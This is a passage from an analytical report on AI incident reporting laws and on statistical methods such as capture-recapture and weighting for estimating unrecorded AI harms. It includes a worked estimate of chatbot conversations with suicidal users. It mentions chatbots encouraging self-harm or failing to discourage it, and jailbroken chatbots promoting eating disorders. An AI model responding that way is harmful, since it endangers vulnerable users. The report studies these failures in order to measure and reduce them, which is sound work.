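| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Since January 2026 | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | From 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

Article 73 reports go to national authorities and Article 55 reports to the EU's AI Office. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which makes the date in the first row uncertain. As of December 2026, none of these laws has produced a public list of incidents that a researcher could compare with the news.

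These registers include failures regardless of whether they are surprising or easy to explain, or whether a famous person was involved. But they have other filters, some of them stricter than a newspaper's.

These registers select incidents most obviously by severity. The two EU articles cover "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition still excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The state laws are narrower, covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Hardly anything in Atherton's list would qualify under either state law. The Indore voice-cloning scam, the wrongly banned Discord accounts and the South African grant recipients who failed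 a face check would all be excluded.

Company size is another filter. Famous AI companies account for 38 of Atherton's 148 titles, about a quarter. Under the Californian and New York laws, the share would be close to 100%, because the duty applies only to a handful of frontier developers. A reasonable argument for this limit is that those developers have the models that could do the most damage. But elite companies would dominate a register built on these laws much more than they dominate anything the press has produced.

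A legal duty to report also works only if the person who has it is willing to comply. In the same list, scams, political influence operations and sexual deepfakes make up 64 of the 148 incidents, or 43%. In most of these cases, the person who knows what happened did it on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues note that, with intentional harm in general, attackers declare nothing and nobody reports failed attacks. Requiring AI companies to report could capture some of these cases if the companies detected the misuse, but the press and the police hear from victims directly.

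The EU's rules could do better than the press on slow harms. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and a breach of anti-discrimination law can count as a serious incident. So if the imaginary model that penalises certain postcodes were in use in the EU, its provider might have to report it, even if no journalist had heard of it. But the provider would first have to look for the pattern, find it, and accept that its own product caused it.

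Confidentiality determines who can learn from a report. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the third draft of the code of practice accompanying the EU's rules asked companies for the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. But if only the authorities can read these reports, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold developers to account. The public would mostly find out about an incident when an authority took action and a journalist wrote about it, as happened with the Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The news factors would therefore still influence which incidents the public hears about, even though they don't influence which ones are reported to the regulator.

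### Whether more companies should have to report

Cases like Avride's are the best argument for wider reporting. Each of its 16 crashes would have revealed little on its own, but together they suggested a fault in how the software changed lanes. In August 2026 the company recalled 223 vehicles to correct it. Journalists could hardly have found that pattern from minor collisions in Dallas and Austin, and Avride's rivals had no way of seeing it.

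NHTSA's older rules, which lacked such a duty, required manufacturers to report deaths only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports arrived only four times a year and didn't identify cars with automated systems. IIHS (2026), an American road safety institute, describes the current order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls compulsory reporting essential to the agency's work.

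Mandatory reporting is also fairer to companies that are open about their failures, because when disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes its near misses looks more dangerous than one that keeps quiet.

The crash reports cost too little for the usual objection, expense, to be very convincing. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, and that all the companies together will spend 19,208 hours a year at a cost of about $2.4 million. That is roughly $250 per report. The agency has also shown that it can drop requirements that achieve little. It used to demand reports of the worst crashes within a day, which forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although its own follow-up often took several days. The limit is now five days, and the estimated annual total has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Most of the 14 comments NHTSA received in 2026 supported extending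 the order.

Some objections are more serious. People misread the numbers, and a company with a large fleet and good sensors may suffer for having both. Publishing mileage alongside crashes, as California's new rules should make possible, would partly solve this. The incentive not to know is harder to remove. Under the federal order, a company has to report what it learns but doesn't have to investigate further, so a manufacturer that improves its crash detection will have more to report than one that leaves its cars poorly connected. A similar rule for chatbots could discourage developers from searching their own logs for harmful conversations. To avoid this, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting, which is more intrusive and raises questions about users' privacy.

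The argument about reporting time is also much stronger outside transport. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million harmful chatbot conversations for 2025. At two hours each, reporting them would take 8 million hours, over 400 times as long as the crash reports, and nobody would read the result. For harms this common and private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems instead of individual reports.

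## Estimating what the record leaves out

Registers exist for only a few kinds of AI failure. For the rest, an analyst has to use the failures that became public to estimate how many did not. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of animal populations, and their method is a natural one to try first.

### Overlap between two lists

A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of the lake's fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works on lists of events. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) explains that researchers have used it to estimate deaths in armed conflicts, where the lists are almost always incomplete and unrepresentative.

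If two lists hold n1 and n2 incidents and share m of them, then:

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the first list contains half of the second. It presumably also contains half of all incidents, so the total is about 200.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind estimating the number of unrecorded incidents from two lists. Being on one list must not make an incident more likely to be on the other, and all incidents must have the same chance of being recorded.

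The method can work well when only one of the lists comes from the news. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared death certificates with *The Guardian*'s news-based list of people killed by American police in 2015 in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*. They put 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only on the official one. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists (1,086 and 523) and dividing by the 487 shared deaths gives an estimated total of about 1,166, so about 44 deaths were on neither list. The newspaper's list contained 93% of the estimated total and the official one only 45%, mainly because coroners often failed to mention the police on the death certificate.

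Journalists and coroners both rely on information from the police, so the two lists may not be independent. Feldman and colleagues allowed for this with an odds ratio between presence on one list and presence on the other:

missed by both = odds ratio × (only on first × only on second) / on both

A ratio of 1 gives the original 44. A ratio of about 2.5, a high value from Lum and Ball's work on killings in Syria, raises the total only to 1,233. The correction is small because the newspaper had already found nearly everyone on the official list.

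It mattered much more for an earlier government estimate of 7,427 police killings over eight years. That estimate was based on two lists, and for one of them, 26 states had relied solely on public media to find deaths. A killing that made the news was probably more likely to be on the other list too. Using odds ratios from five other countries, Lum and Ball raised the estimate to about 10,000.

### Why two news-based lists mislead

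The AIID and the AIM are the obvious pair of lists for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen in a year, and 200 of them are newsworthy. Two databases each have a 60% chance of recording any given newsworthy incident and a 2% chance of recording any of the other 800.

| | All incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
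| Newsworthy | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| Other | 800 | 16 | 16 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 136 | 72.3 |

The estimated total is 136 × 136 / 72.3, or about 256. Since the two lists hold about 200 different incidents between them, an analyst would conclude that only 56 are missing, when 800 actually are. The overlap is large because both databases catch the same prominent cases, so it is not a sign of good coverage.

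Unequal chances of detection are enough to cause this, even though neither database copies the other. *Probit models for capture–recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) calls them a "common culprit" when biologists underestimate animal populations. Feldman and colleagues' correction would not help much. An odds ratio of 2.5 raises the estimate to about 340, but the right answer requires an odds ratio of about 14, and two lists aren't enough to determine which value is right.

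An analyst could try estimating the two groups separately. For the newsworthy incidents, this gives 120 × 120 / 72 = 200, which is correct. For the others, the two lists will usually have no incidents in common, so the formula divides by zero. If they share one incident, the estimate is 16 × 16 / 1 = 256, still far below the true 800.

Shared news sources cause a further problem. Suppose instead that all 1,000 incidents are equally newsworthy, journalists publish 200 of them, and each database catches 60% of those 200. The lists again hold 120 incidents each and share 72, so the estimate is 200, which is the number of incidents published rather than the number that happened. Such an estimate could still help to show how many published incidents the databases miss, but not how many the press left out.

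Mistakes in matching push the estimate the other way. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025), an AIM entry, combines a Texas mother's lawsuit with a report on harmful chatbots. The same report seems to be behind the AI Incident Database's *At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots, Including Jailbroken Models, Allegedly Promote Eating Disorders*, but it's unclear whether the two entries count as one incident. If the analyst in the example overlooked 12 of the 72 matches, the estimate would rise to just over 300, and the mistake would happen to bring it closer to the truth.

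A third list would let analysts estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. It would help most if its cases came from outside the news, such as from courts or complaints to a regulator, because a third database of news stories could miss nearly all of the same 800 incidents.

### Weighting each recorded incident

If an analyst knows each incident's inclusion probability, one list is enough. The analyst counts each recorded incident as 1 divided by that probability, a method known as inverse-probability weighting. List A then gives:

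120 / 0.6 + 16 / 0.02 = 200 + 800 = 1,000

Weighting also corrects proportions. Newsworthy incidents make up 88% of list A but 20% of the weighted total. This could matter for a study such as *Whose Risks Count?*, which measures how often companies' filings missed the risks behind their AI incidents and warns that the rate may differ for companies that get less coverage.

The probabilities are hard to determine, and when they are low, a small error can change the estimate a lot. If the 800 obscure incidents each had a 1% chance of entering the list, instead of the 2% the analyst assumed, each recorded case should count as 100 incidents rather than 50. The list could also easily contain 12 or 20 such incidents by chance instead of 16, which would change the estimated number of obscure incidents to 600 or 1,000.

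Estimating the probability that a failure is recorded requires a baseline, and a weight calculated for one kind of failure may be wrong for another. The AIID seems to contain about 1% of reportable robotaxi crashes, so each recorded crash might represent about 100. We can't use that figure to estimate how many unfair hiring decisions each recorded one represents.

Weighting cannot account for incidents that have zero probability of being recorded. If another 500 incidents happen that nobody can detect, none of them will be on the list to be weighted. The estimate stays at 1,000 although the true total is 1,500, and nobody could find the error from the data alone.

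For the AIM, this applies to any harm that no news outlet reports. The OECD has been developing an open submission process, which could capture some of these harms. It wouldn't help with the imaginary credit-scoring model, because nobody knows about the harm. Someone would have to look for it directly, for example by sending lenders applications that are identical except for the postcode.

### A narrower question

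Mengesha and colleagues don't try to estimate all AI harm. They ask whether one kind of harm is growing, and whether it is growing faster than the use that makes it possible. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that has four parts. In their main case these are:

- **Subject:** conversations between chatbots and users in the United States.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
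- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages the thoughts or the self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. News-based databases provide only a lower bound on harm.

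The results lead to one of four classifications:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the question is unclassifiable.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The lower bound comes from the AI Incident Database's two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The harm count rises from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, and two composite entries account for nearly all of that increase. One is the entry on 10,000 harmful chatbots. The other, *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, draws on a statement OpenAI published in October 2025.

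Neither entry counts the event in the monitoring question. The first counts chatbots, not conversations. The second counts ChatGPT users who showed signs of a crisis, even if ChatGPT responded well to them. The range makes little sense even as a count of users, because about 1.2 million ChatGPT users may express suicidal thoughts in a typical week, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. So 10,014 is not a reliable lower bound.

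Mengesha and colleagues' procedure also rules out inferring a trend from a database if either year has fewer than three matches. The AIID had only two matches for 2024, yet they describe the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate.

That estimate is at Tier 2 and has three steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. The number rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
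2. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to every chatbot in both years gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

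Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure about threefold, so the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The classification is "Mitigating", with medium confidence.

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Both factors are rough judgements. The team then simulated many combinations of values, which gave probabilities of 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. On these assumptions, the rate of harm in 2025 could have been from about 0.2 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate.

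The third step is the weakest because OpenAI deliberately tests its models on difficult conversations and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The trend could still be right if the tests exaggerate every model's failures equally.

But OpenAI's figures differ on the size of the improvement. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, while a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. Harm per conversation would still have fallen if the improvement were smaller, but the classification would be less certain.

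Annual totals also don't show the rise and fall in harm during 2025. On Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (60% of 0.15% of 34 million). The number peaked in July 2025 and fell to about 29,000 by December, close to the January 2024 level, although harm was higher in 2025 as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

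### When the evidence supports no answer

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three of their five worked cases. One of the three concerns wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, like that of Angela Lipps. Only a few such arrests are documented each year, while seven federal agencies made about 60,000 facial recognition searches between 2018 and April 2023. State and local police make most such searches, and nobody systematically counts them. The true number of wrongful arrests could therefore be close to the documented number or far above it.

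Recorded data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who supplied the data. An analyst forced to answer could have chosen either trend.

The AIID's assessed count of deepfake investment scam victims went from 13–1,101 in 2024 to 23–970,166 in 2025. These ranges are compatible with almost any change. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by about half, but Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether attempted scams had grown faster.

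### Whether a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. The reasoning is simple:

growth in recorded incidents = growth in actual incidents × change in inclusion probability

If a database records 2% of incidents in each of two years, its count grows at the same rate as the number of incidents. A news wave in only one of those years makes incidents more likely to be recorded that year, so the two growth rates differ.

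The self-harm case suggests that such changes happen. Matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in the AIM, while estimated harm rose only 1.7-fold. Even the individual cases tripled in both databases, though the numbers are tiny.

Continuity is a likely reason. Once suicides linked to chatbots were in the news, each development could add an entry to the OECD's AIM, even if chatbots were behaving no worse than before. *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), an entry dated 8 October, concerns two teenagers. *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) followed on 10 November and covers several lawsuits and reports. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) appeared a day later and covers seven lawsuits in California.

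A count can also mislead when every inclusion probability stays the same. Suppose that the year after the earlier example also has 1,000 incidents, this time with 100 newsworthy ones and 900 others. List A would then include 60 + 18 = 78 incidents instead of 136, a 43% fall, even though the total had not changed. The bias cancels out of a comparison between years only if the mix of incidents is stable too.

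Conversely, a stable average can hide changes. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records include 62–81% of deaths and 53–72% of fatal incidents. The overall share of unreported deaths was fairly stable over time. But according to the study, large incidents may have become more likely to be recorded while the average incident became smaller.

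News waves are less of a threat to Mengesha and colleagues' main estimate, because it relies mostly on OpenAI's figures rather than counts of articles. But the bias in those figures can also change over time. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so any difference between ChatGPT and its rivals matters more in the later period. If the rivals responded badly twice as often, using ChatGPT's rate for everyone would understate the harm by 17% at the start and 29% at the end. OpenAI also expects to keep refining its definitions and methods, and says that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A change in what it counts as a sign of suicidal intent could therefore be mistaken for a change in its users.
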